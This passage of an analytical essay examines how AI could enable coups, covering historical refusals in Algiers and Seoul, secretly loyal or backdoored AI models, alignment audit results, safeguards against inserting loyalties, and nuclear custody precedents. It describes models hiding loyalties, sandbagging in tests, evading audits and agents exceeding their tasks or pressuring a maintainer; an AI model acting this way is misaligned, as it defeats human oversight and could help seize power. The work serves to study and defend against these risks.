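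The 49.7% success rate does not mean that any given plot has an even chance. Capozza's *When Coups Win* points out that plotters choose when to act, and do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. If they want power about as much as they fear execution, they will wait until their chances pass one half, and the recorded success rate will stay near one half however strong or weak their governments are. If AI made coups easier, the first sign might therefore be more attempts, with the same share succeeding.

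Powell and Thyne's count excludes plots and rumours, so it omits plots that collapsed because one officer refused to join, and it probably understates how often refusal works. It also excludes power grabs by a sitting chief executive. President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea would not be counted, though it was an executive coup attempt and depended on followers as much as any other.

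Coup success rates vary greatly with who leads the attempt. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) classifies 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 by the leader's political position. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it, most of whom held middle or lower ranks. The classification depends more on position than on rank, so Colonel Nasser of Egypt counts as an outsider in 1952 and an insider in 1954, when he was a member of the junta and pushed aside General Naguib.

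Singh sorted his cases by rank alone and also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. He thinks other officers are more likely to believe a general who claims to have won. Sutton objects that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more force. But majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, and Capozza finds that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, so Singh's explanation looks better.

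The director of the invented unit is hard to place on either scale. The director sees ministers every week, as an insider does, but most colonels don't know the unit exists. They would have little reason to believe a broadcast in which the director, a stranger to them, claimed the army's support.

### Refusal in Algiers and Seoul

On the night of 21 April 1961, French paratroopers seized Algiers on behalf of four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller. The generals wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Challe had commanded all French forces there until the year before and expected them to follow him. Some senior officers joined, some refused, and many waited to see what the others would do.

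On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every French citizen, and above all every soldier, to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts all over Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many then ignored rebel officers, held back vehicles or stayed in barracks. Pilots flew transport aircraft to France, out of the rebels' reach. By 26 April the putsch was over. The broadcast worked much as Singh would expect, since each conscript learned what de Gaulle wanted and knew that the others had heard it. The conscripts' own convictions also helped, because most wanted to go home rather than fight on for French Algeria.

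France was also preparing a nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara that week. According to one later account, Challe asked the general in charge of the site not to explode the device and to keep it for the rebels. The general took his orders from Paris, and his team set it off on 25 April, with a yield well below the planned one. How far the putsch hurried the test remains disputed. The rebels would have struggled to use an experimental device without the specialists who had prepared it, but exploding it put it out of their reach for good. A government cannot count on doing the same with an AI model, because a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, may survive on another computer.

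In South Korea in December 2024, the orders came from the president himself. Yoon announced martial law at about 10.30 pm, and special forces set out for the National Assembly by helicopter. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled flights through the capital's restricted airspace, delayed the helicopters for around 40 minutes because nobody would tell him their purpose. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he had been ordered to bring legislators out of the building and had told a follow-up unit not to cross the bridge leading to it. Many of the soldiers who arrived were plainly reluctant to use force against the staff and citizens in their way. At about 1 am, all 190 legislators who had reached the chamber voted to lift martial law.

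The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that he had ordered a commander to have legislators dragged out, which he denied. It also found that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

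Few of the soldiers in Seoul openly refused orders. They asked questions, waited for clearer instructions and moved slowly. General McClellan had stalled in much the same way when Lincoln told him to cross the Potomac, though Lincoln's order was lawful and the Koreans' orders were not. AI systems that carried out every instruction promptly would have been more useful to both Lincoln and Yoon.

### Coups by very few soldiers

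Some plotters have needed very few followers. Davidson and colleagues cite three African cases from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

The Gabonese case is weaker than it looks because French troops restored M'Ba within about two days, so the coup failed by the seven-day test that Powell and Thyne use. It took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Davidson and colleagues state. The coup in Dahomey removed Soglo for good, but its leader, Major Maurice Kouandété, could not keep the presidency, which went to another officer, Alphonse Alley, within days. In Ghana, the leader was Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant who had already ruled the country for several months in 1979 and was popular in the ranks. Soldiers who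 heard him on the radio therefore had some reason to think that others would accept him.

The small numbers count only the people who started each coup, but thousands of other soldiers also had to stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons they might, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of important officers, confusion about what is happening, and inertia. Ten soldiers were enough in Ghana because the rest of the army did not stop them. The Algiers generals had the support of whole regiments and still failed.

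### The argument that machines could replace followers

Davidson and colleagues argue from four premises that a military coup could succeed without human followers. The first is that AI systems can do the work of soldiers and staff. The second is that the people who build and buy these systems can decide whom they obey. The third is that control of part of a country's forces is enough to take power. The fourth is that competition between states will push armies to deploy such systems before they are safe. If all four hold, one person could seize a state that no one could have seized alone before.

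Unlike a colonel, who has to worry about ending up on the losing side, a machine built to obey would follow its orders whatever the plotters' chances. Plotters would not need to bluff it about their strength, and a loyal government could not win it back by appearing confident.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone plotting a coup. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Soldiers and police officers, for example, have some discretion over whom to arrest, how hard to push a crowd and whether to shoot, and their own sense of right and wrong guides how they use it. Every job that an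 army or police force automates removes a little of this discretion, even when the only motive is to save money.

This makes the coup argument more plausible, because a leader who had never considered a coup could find that years of routine automation had made one possible.

### Can AI do the work of soldiers?

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over physical as well as mental work. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. They also say that matching people at every task would first require significant technical progress, so the falling price is not evidence that robots will soon be able to do so.

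Until then, machines depend on people for fuel, spare parts, repairs and working networks. The ground crews who charge and arm the invented unit's drones outnumber its 30 members, and the director does not command them. If they heard that the director was moving against the government, they could disable the drones, as French conscripts disabled their vehicles in 1961.

Davidson and colleagues could answer that robots will eventually do the maintenance as well, or that a strike by mechanics could come too late. The vote in Seoul came about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, so a strike that began the next morning would not have affected it. The ground crews are therefore a strong check only if the drones cannot fly without them and the crews know what the flight is for. Most of that protection is lost if the ministry keeps the aircraft armed and ready at all times or tells the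 crews nothing.

### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it belongs to. With secret loyalty, by contrast, the system only appears to serve its institution. Davidson and colleagues do not think singular loyalty will arise by default, because they expect strong pressure to make military and government systems follow the law.

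They worry that it could come about through a series of defensible decisions. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders, and nobody can easily object. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots obey the president.

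The priority is hard to settle, even for people who want to settle it. A machine that refused every order of doubtful legality would be useless in war, but if it accepted its commander's word on the law, it could not act as a check on the commander. General Arthur, the imagined officer whose lawyers disagreed about the president's deployment, could at least phone other people and read the newspapers. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually know less than people do about their situation and are easier to fool.

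Developers could train military AI systems to refuse orders that would help a coup, as they already train commercial models to decline some requests. But further training can remove those refusals, and a leader with authority over the supplier or the contract could ask for a version without them. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a leader with good AI advisers might find legal arguments that get an AI system to comply, even though no human officer would take them seriously.

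The objection is stronger from the plotter's side. Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to train their systems for coups. They expect the systems to have no training on the subject, so systems that normally obey might or might not do so in a coup. A plotter would have to rely on behaviour that nobody had observed. Some agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests went beyond their assigned task, which suggests that this would be unsafe. The plotter would again be unsure of followers, this time machines, unless there was a way to find out in advance what they would do. Governments therefore have a reason to decide who may test how military AI systems would respond to a coup, and to have people outside the command team keep a record of every test.

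### Is part of a force enough?

Humans still hold most of the world's weapons, and they will hold most of the weapons in any army for some years after it begins to automate. Davidson and colleagues argue that this may not prevent a coup, because successful plotters have often controlled only a few battalions while other units stood aside.

The record supports these claims for human plotters, but it is less clear that it would carry over to machines. The officers Singh describes stood aside partly because they did not want to shoot at comrades. An officer facing a line of drones would not have that reason to hold back, and might fight sooner than one facing another regiment. Nothing would keep the drones from firing on the officer either, unless someone had built in a restraint. A coup by machines could therefore meet more resistance than Rawlings did in Ghana and also be bloodier, though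 no case exists to test this.

Plotters with AI would also still have to persuade the human part of the army that resistance was hopeless. An unknown director who controlled several hundred drones might seem frightening, but colonels would doubt that the drones could keep control once their batteries ran out. A popular head of government with the same drones would have a much better chance, since many officers would see obedience as both lawful and safe. Partial automation therefore probably adds more to the danger of an executive coup than to that of a coup by the command team.

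### Will competition hurry deployment?

Davidson and colleagues accept that armies will be cautious about fully autonomous forces. But they expect rivalry between states to overcome this caution, especially once AI speeds up weapons research and each state fears that another will pull ahead. A government that believes it faces defeat may prefer badly vetted machines to losing, and may dismiss the risk of a coup as speculation.

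Competition also gives armies a reason to be careful, because a weapon that fails or obeys the wrong person can lose a war. Generals have their own reasons to keep their forces from answering directly to a politician or a secret unit. This caution will probably hold in peacetime, but it is much less reliable in the early weeks of a war that is going badly, when few people will want to delay a weapon that seems to work. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude suggests that the effects of a rushed deployment would outlast the emergency.

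### Could the plotter lose power to the AI?

A person who seizes a state with AI systems instead of human supporters depends completely on those systems. If the systems have their own goals, the coup may end up serving those goals rather than the plotter's, a risk that should frighten a sensible plotter.

Davidson and colleagues agree that AI systems could turn on a coup plotter, but they do not think this makes coups much less likely. A plotter would be less likely to use systems that were obviously disobedient. But a system that hid its aims and served the plotter well until it no longer needed to would give no warning, and the coup could succeed for a while before the plotter also lost control. Civilian authority would lose whether or not the plotter kept control. The risk deters only people who believe in it, and ambitious people often overestimate how well they control their allies.

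### What exists in late 2026

The four premises have been met to very different degrees. The table separates what was already true in October 2026 from what is still an assumption.

| Premise | Already true | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work of personnel | AI does part of the planning, analysis and paperwork | Robots that can replace most infantry, ground crews and repair teams |
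| Designers can set its loyalty | Training makes models follow some instructions and refuse others, with lapses | Obedience reliable enough for a plotter to depend on |
| Part of a force is enough | A few soldiers have taken power when others stood aside | Machines that can hold a capital against people who resist |
| Competition hurries deployment | The US military has adopted AI quickly for staff work and targeting | Wide deployment of fully autonomous forces |

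On this evidence, a command team could not carry out a coup with AI alone today. It would need soldiers on the streets, and those soldiers would ask the same questions as the soldiers in Algiers and Seoul. But the argument holds even if the forecasts in the right-hand column don't all come true at once. Davidson and colleagues also describe how AI could help an ordinary coup or a slow executive one, both of which need far less automation. A head of government who already controls the police and the courts may need AI only for the surveillance and paperwork that officials would otherwise refuse to do.

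### Which checks weaken

Automation weakens the checks on a coup at different times. Warnings become less likely early on, because fewer people know of the plot. The slow compliance that helped save the Korean assembly disappears job by job, as machines take over tasks in which somebody used to ask what an order was for. Colonel Kim's job of approving flights, for example, is routine work, and a ministry might automate it to save money without thinking about coups.

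Automation also weakens appeals to the ranks. De Gaulle could appeal directly to the rebel generals' conscripts because they had radios and could decide for themselves whom to obey. Such a speech would not stop several hundred drones unless the courts or the legislature already had a way to countermand the drones' orders that the command team could not disable. Human officers may also become easier to mislead. If most of them rely on the same AI adviser for information about events, whoever controls the adviser can influence which side they believe is winning. Giving armed bodies separate commands and separate suppliers, as in counterbalancing, would make this harder.

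Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup have also helped bring down new rulers, as a general strike did in Germany in 1920. Davidson and colleagues expect such resistance to lose much of its effect if AI can keep the economy and the ministries running. They add that new rulers could replace even their own supporters with machines. This gives potential accomplices a selfish reason to refuse. If the director invited an engineer to join a plot, the engineer would have to consider whether the director would still need engineers afterwards.

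## Hidden loyalties in AI systems and the audits that look for them

A plotter who cannot tell whether military AI systems would obey in a coup might try to give them a secret loyalty years earlier, during their development. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state, an executive at the company that built the model, or the director of the invented unit.

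Singular loyalty is open, so public scrutiny may be enough to deal with it, but finding a secret loyalty takes technical work. If the supplier announces that the unit's agents will put the director's orders above the law, the legislative committee can hold a hearing and refuse to pay for them. If the agents are secretly loyal to the director, the supplier promises that they obey the law and they do obey it in every test, so the committee has nothing to object to.

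Accidental misalignment differs from a secret loyalty because nobody intended the aims that training left in the system. Davidson and colleagues note that a misaligned system might also deceive people strategically. But a secret loyalty is planted by someone for someone's benefit, so investigators can start by listing the people and states with the means and motive to corrupt the unit's agents. They can then test whether the agents favour anyone on the list over comparable people, as *a research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests. Such a list would not have helped with the agents that attacked outsiders during AISI's cybersecurity challenge, because those agents were serving nobody's hidden interests.

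A model's behaviour alone may not show whether anyone intended it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behaviour did not come from a secret loyalty, but a model with one might behave in much the same way.

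A backdoor is narrower than a secret loyalty because it makes a model do one fixed thing when a particular trigger appears, such as making a drone hold its fire at vehicles with a certain marking. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that serve their beneficiary flexibly, in situations nobody planned for. Such agents might work out from the minister's correspondence that the unit is about to close, and omit the strongest evidence for closure from their next report. The research agenda places backdoors and flexible loyalties on a single range, according to how many situations trigger the behaviour and how freely the model then chooses what to do.

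In experiments, researchers have produced models with concealed objectives, including narrow loyalties to a chosen beneficiary. It is unclear whether anyone can yet produce flexible loyalties. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf, but may acquire both in the near future. During AISI's tests, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, which suggests that part of the ability already exists.

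### A mole with thousands of copies

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of being a mole who secretly serves an enemy. The army should expect about 10 moles, and the chance that all 1,000 are moles is practically zero. Now suppose the army runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is secretly loyal to an enemy. The expected number of disloyal agents is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. A human mole's loyal colleagues may notice something odd, but a disloyal agent's colleagues could all be disloyal too.

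Copying also helps investigators. An auditor can restart the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and compare the answers. Unlike a human suspect, the restarted model doesn't remember earlier tests and can't use them to prepare for the next one. What the auditor learns about one copy should hold for the rest if they are identical. But Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI workforce might instead consist of many variants of one compromised model, whose loyalty survived later training.

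A human mole may recruit others, but a compromised AI model could also influence how its successors are trained and tested. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, write that Anthropic already uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and help assess whether new models are aligned.

Davidson and colleagues expect the first secret loyalty to be the hardest to insert, because honest models might detect and oppose the attempt, while compromised models would help insert later ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model could pass on a secret loyalty through the training data it writes for its successor. If the unit replaced its agents with a newer version from the same supplier, the new agents might have the same loyalty. People who follow the development closely could prevent this, but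 a company that automates its research will have fewer of them.

### When the best inspector is a suspect

In 1944 British intelligence put Kim Philby, who was secretly a Soviet agent, in charge of its section for countering Soviet espionage. A government inspecting an AI system could make a similar mistake by relying on the people who built or run it, since they usually know it best.

The supplier and the invented unit's six engineers are the obvious candidates to audit its agents. The supplier knows how it trained the model, and the engineers know how the agents have behaved since. But either could have inserted a loyalty, the supplier during the original training and the engineers through further training after delivery. The legislative committee has no reason to corrupt the agents, though it has no engineers and no computers to run them on.

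Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are most likely to attack AI systems in this general way. Davidson and colleagues, who focus on secret loyalties, worry most about executives at leading AI companies. Both concerns may be justified, but executives are harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and the weights directly.

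Davidson and colleagues point out that exclusive access makes independent inspection harder, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the people they were checking. The leading project could also refuse to show them the weights or the training data, citing safety, national security or commercial secrecy, and these reasons will often be genuine. A secretly loyal model might deliberately underperform in tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

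Internal auditors have access but lack independence, while outside auditors may be independent but lack access. Davidson and colleagues suggest using both when a company will not open everything to outsiders. They also mention that auditors might query sensitive data through an AI system that cannot reveal it, though somebody would have to vouch for that system. The research agenda advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the model under test. A legal right to inspect and buying from several suppliers would also help, but inspectors have to understand what the engineers give them.

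### What an alignment audit examines

Most audits begin with behavioural tests, in which auditors put a model in many situations and look for patterns in what it does. To test the unit's agents, they might write one set of messages in which the minister plans to close the unit and another in which the minister plans to double its budget, then check whether the agents' advice is less honest when the unit is at risk. Auditors only need to be able to talk to the model. But there are far more possible situations than anyone can try, and Anthropic notes that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests alone inadequate for national security.

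Auditors with the weights can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They could check whether the director's name changes the agents' decisions more than the names of other officials of the same rank. The result would be difficult to interpret because agents in a defence ministry ought to react to the name of the person who commands them. The auditor has to distinguish ordinary knowledge of who gives the orders from loyalty to that person over the law.

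Training data can show what somebody tried to teach the model, which is useful because questioning the model may reveal nothing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five ways of auditing a model from outside. According to the research agenda, these failed under realistic conditions to distinguish models with narrow secret loyalties from ordinary ones, and asking the models directly never worked. But inspecting the data may not expose a skilled attacker either, because a model can pick up traits from data that looks harmless to a reader. The largest datasets also contain trillions of words and word fragments, so auditors depend on automatic filters, and even a very accurate filter misses some bad material.

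The remaining evidence is the record of how people developed the model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training code, the history of changes to it, and logs of what researchers and their AI assistants did. Inserting a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual code, which would stand out more in these records than in the finished model, but auditors would still have to notice it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors searched complete records of AI research projects for deliberate sabotage. They struggled to find it even though they knew that each project had a 50% chance of containing some. A ministry's auditors would not know the odds, and would probably have more material and less time.

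### How often audits succeed

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, to get high scores in ways its developers did not want, and asked teams of human auditors to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

Accounts of the result differ. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Davidson and colleagues write that a team which could only converse with the model failed and that all four teams with access to the training data succeeded, which would make five teams. Three out of four is probably right, since Marks was involved in both the experiment and *AuditBench*, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. In both accounts one team failed. If it was the team that could only converse with the model,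 as Davidson and colleagues write, access to the training data mattered a great deal.

Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audit in January 2026. They gave a human auditor five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor then studied the results for two hours and classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about the three that sabotaged work. The agent's overall report identified only one of those three. The agent had usually noticed the evidence in individual conversations but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

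This test was easy in one important way, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their goals. One of them referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its written reasoning. An audit that catches such models would be useful to a ministry, but a competent plotter would presumably take more care to conceal a model's loyalty.

*AuditBench* comes closer to that harder case. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and seldom disclose it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model many times with different sets of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. The average success rate across tools was about 22% for the hardest group of models, and no tool did much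 better than ordinary conversation on that group.

These figures are generous in some ways. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and counted as successful if any was right. Every model also had something to find, so the main results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound one. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have done better. The most effective tools were improved ways of questioning, while tools that read internal activity helped with some models and made results worse with others. Banerjee and Aarne are more confident in internal methods, which they say can often find backdoors that outside testing misses. It is not yet clear whether that advantage will hold for models trained to resist an audit.

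The *AuditBench* rates give a rough idea of how much a clean result should reassure a minister. Let c be the chance, before the audit, that the agents have a secret loyalty, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never accuses a sound model, the chance that a model which passes is disloyal is

c(1 − d) ÷ [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

If the minister starts with c at 5%, a pass lowers the risk to about 2.2% when d is 58%, but only to 3.9% when d is 22%. Repeating the same audit would lower the risk by less than the formula suggests, because a method that missed a loyalty once will tend to miss it again.

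Newer methods try to find hidden behaviour without requiring auditors to guess what it is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) observes that existing detectors generally work only if the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, and proposes comparing a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean reference model. This would suit a ministry that feared tampering after delivery, but if it suspects the supplier, there may be no clean model to compare. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The method has so far been tested only in controlled settings and has not been compared with other audit methods.

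Another approach is to train an add-on that makes a model describe in words what its later training taught it. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an earlier version of this method worked poorly on models whose training differed from the examples used to train the add-on. Their improved version scored 4.7 percentage points higher on *AuditBench*. This weakness still matters here, because someone planting a hidden loyalty has strong reason to use an unusual training method.

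All these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. This matters less for secret loyalties, because somebody plants those too. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models received narrow, explicit training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty spread through a model's whole development. As of late 2026, a good audit would probably catch a crude loyalty, but nobody can honestly certify that a model has no carefully hidden one.

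### Making a loyalty harder to insert

Since detection is unreliable, developers also need to prevent people from inserting loyalties. One method is separation of duties. Davidson and colleagues propose that one team write the model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. A second team would write general code for turning specifications into training data, a third would produce the data for the particular model, and a fourth would run the training. Someone confined to one stage would find it much harder to plant a loyalty than someone who could influence all of them. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of the different stages even after AI can do the work itself.

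Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the teams that filter training data, but concede that this slows work and may make the filters worse. It also gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole process. The invented unit is too small to divide this way, because splitting six engineers into four teams would leave some teams with one member. A government could instead require the supplier to separate its teams, and could stop the unit from retraining the model on its own.

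Review of changes is a second barrier, and its strength depends on who chooses the reviewer. Suppose one of the six engineers wants to make a harmful change that a colleague must approve, and each of the other five has a 5% chance of agreeing to help. If someone outside the team assigns the reviewer at random, there is a 5% chance that the reviewer will agree. If the engineer can choose the reviewer, the chance that at least one of the five would agree is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. However, an engineer who does not know which colleague is willing risks asking an honest one.

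Copies of a single AI model should not count as separate reviewers. If the same compromised model writes a change and checks it, the check adds very little. The rules must also apply to senior people, because a chief executive who can waive a review could do so to insert a loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the safeguards by asking a trusted team to try to insert a loyalty under realistic conditions. Without such a test, a company does not know whether its rules work.

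### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

A fingerprint shows whether a model has changed. Suppose the supplier delivers the unit's model on 1 March. That day, an official from outside the unit runs the weights through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to change the file, even by one weight, and keep the same string. The official gives copies of the string to the ministry, the committee and the supplier.

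On 1 June the official repeats the calculation. If an engineer retrained the model in April to favour the director and replaced the original file with the new version, the two strings will differ. If the strings match, the file contains exactly the weights that arrived on 1 March.

But suppose an executive at the supplier had planted a loyalty in January. The official would have fingerprinted a disloyal model, and the fingerprint would match in June and at every later check. A match cannot show that the model was sound on 1 March. For that, the ministry has to rely on the audit it carried out before accepting the model, and the results of that audit are uncertain.

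The check can also miss changes made after delivery. An engineer might run a different model while leaving the approved file on a disk for the official to inspect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want regular checks of the model in use, ideally enforced by hardware. The agents' standing instructions need their own fingerprint because they are separate from the weights and a new instruction could contain the trigger for a backdoor. A director who held the only copy of the original fingerprint could replace it along with the model.

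Fingerprints are much less useful during training because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare. Developers could save a detailed record of every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require enormous storage. They would like auditors to be able to repeat a training run and get the same result, which is difficult because training normally involves some randomness. Each legitimate update also changes the fingerprint, so a ministry that accepts monthly updates needs an audit every month and will be tempted to skip one during a war.

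A government that decides to use the agents anyway can still restrict and record their actions. According to the research agenda, strong monitoring should confine a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, unless whoever corrupted the model also corrupted the monitor. Davidson and colleagues are more cautious about weapons, because reviewing logs afterwards helps when a plotter needs many bad actions from a system, but with a military system, one might be enough.

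## Requiring several people to approve an order: lessons from nuclear weapons

Reviewing a log afterwards cannot undo a drone strike, so a government may want to require consent before its AI unit acts. Under multi-party approval, an order takes effect only when a set number of separate people agree to it. The United States has used such rules for its nuclear weapons since the 1940s. It faced a problem like the one a command team poses, because a single bomber crew could now destroy a city. At first it kept the bombs away from the crews who would drop them. Later it gave the crews the bombs but tried to withhold the codes needed to use them.

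### Civilian custody and how it ended

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of US atomic bombs to a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilian commissioners. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the agency's board and manage its daily work. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), some supporters of the act feared that armed forces with authoritarian training would not be responsive enough to the public will. The act still let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the military.

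Officers soon asked for the bombs. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the committee that linked the armed forces with the commission, wrote that the forces needed actual custody to be ready at all times. A 1948 memorandum argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to combat units, because an essential action may not happen when "a single function is to be controlled by two masters". It added that crews had to handle a weapon before they could trust it. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

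In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. In July, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked him to transfer custody of the weapons to the military. Truman refused, and said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities".

Civilian custody was limited in practice. At a storage site called Baker, 11 commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs and practised assembling them. The commission did not have the staff to do this work itself. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the military from taking the bombs, but they could have told Washington. Their presence made a secret seizure difficult, but Truman relied on officers' obedience to prevent an open one.

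The commission then gradually lost custody. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so in 1950 Truman could send the other parts to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers while the commission kept the cores at home. In April 1951 he transferred a small number of complete weapons to the military. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, had learned of the military's request on his own, and Truman had already decided by the time they met. A history attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to the national security adviser in 1961, describes a compromise of June 1956 that let the commission appoint military officers as its own "custodians". Officers could then hold weapons on the commission's behalf, even though civilian custody was meant to keep weapons out of military hands.

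When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had about 1,000 bombs, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen, according to the historian Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012). When he left in 1961, there were about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. Wellerstein attributes the change to several causes rather than a single decision. The Cold War made speed seem more important, later commissioners fought less hard for custody, and newer weapons had cores that were hard to remove. He adds that designers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had been the main concern. A ministry that wants outsiders to hold an essential part of an AI system should likewise say so before engineers build it.

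### Two people and a coded lock

Once officers held the weapons, control depended on procedures and devices. The two-person rule requires two qualified people, each watching the other, whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls. In the underground centres that controlled Minuteman missiles, two crew members had to turn keys at the same moment. AMU Edge, citing the US Air Force's museum, reports that the locks were 12 feet apart and that a crew in a second launch centre or an airborne command post also had to agree.

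This protects well against one person who is disturbed or corrupt. It protects much less against a command that has decided to defy the government, because both crew members serve in the same force and answer to the same general, who can also choose who is on duty.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. The idea gained support because American nuclear weapons were spread across Europe, many of them assigned to allied forces. The National Security Archive describes fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might fire one. It reports that President Kennedy halted further shipments until plans for locks were in hand. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American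 units.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told the president a week earlier what the locks could do. He listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, stopping American or allied troops from using their weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle, and making a weapon useless to an organised group that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. They could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

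He also made a large concession to the military by accepting that any level of command could hold the code, including the officer guarding the weapon if circumstances required it. If that officer had the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been before the lock was added, and about as easy to misuse.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the missiles in American silos. In August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision about locks for Minuteman until they had studied a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

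Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, alleged in 2004 that the air force had eventually complied in form only, setting the unlocking code to 00000000 and leaving it there until 1977 because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. After press reports repeated the claim, a congressional committee demanded an answer. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's reply that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

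Blair (2015) responded by citing the air force's own manuals. According to a 1973 manual, the eight code switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other number, and a crew member only had to turn a separate switch to unlock the missiles. After new panels arrived in 1977, crews had to enter a code that came with the launch order. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's internal history for that year, which describes removing the unlocking code from the launch centres so that they could no longer launch independently.

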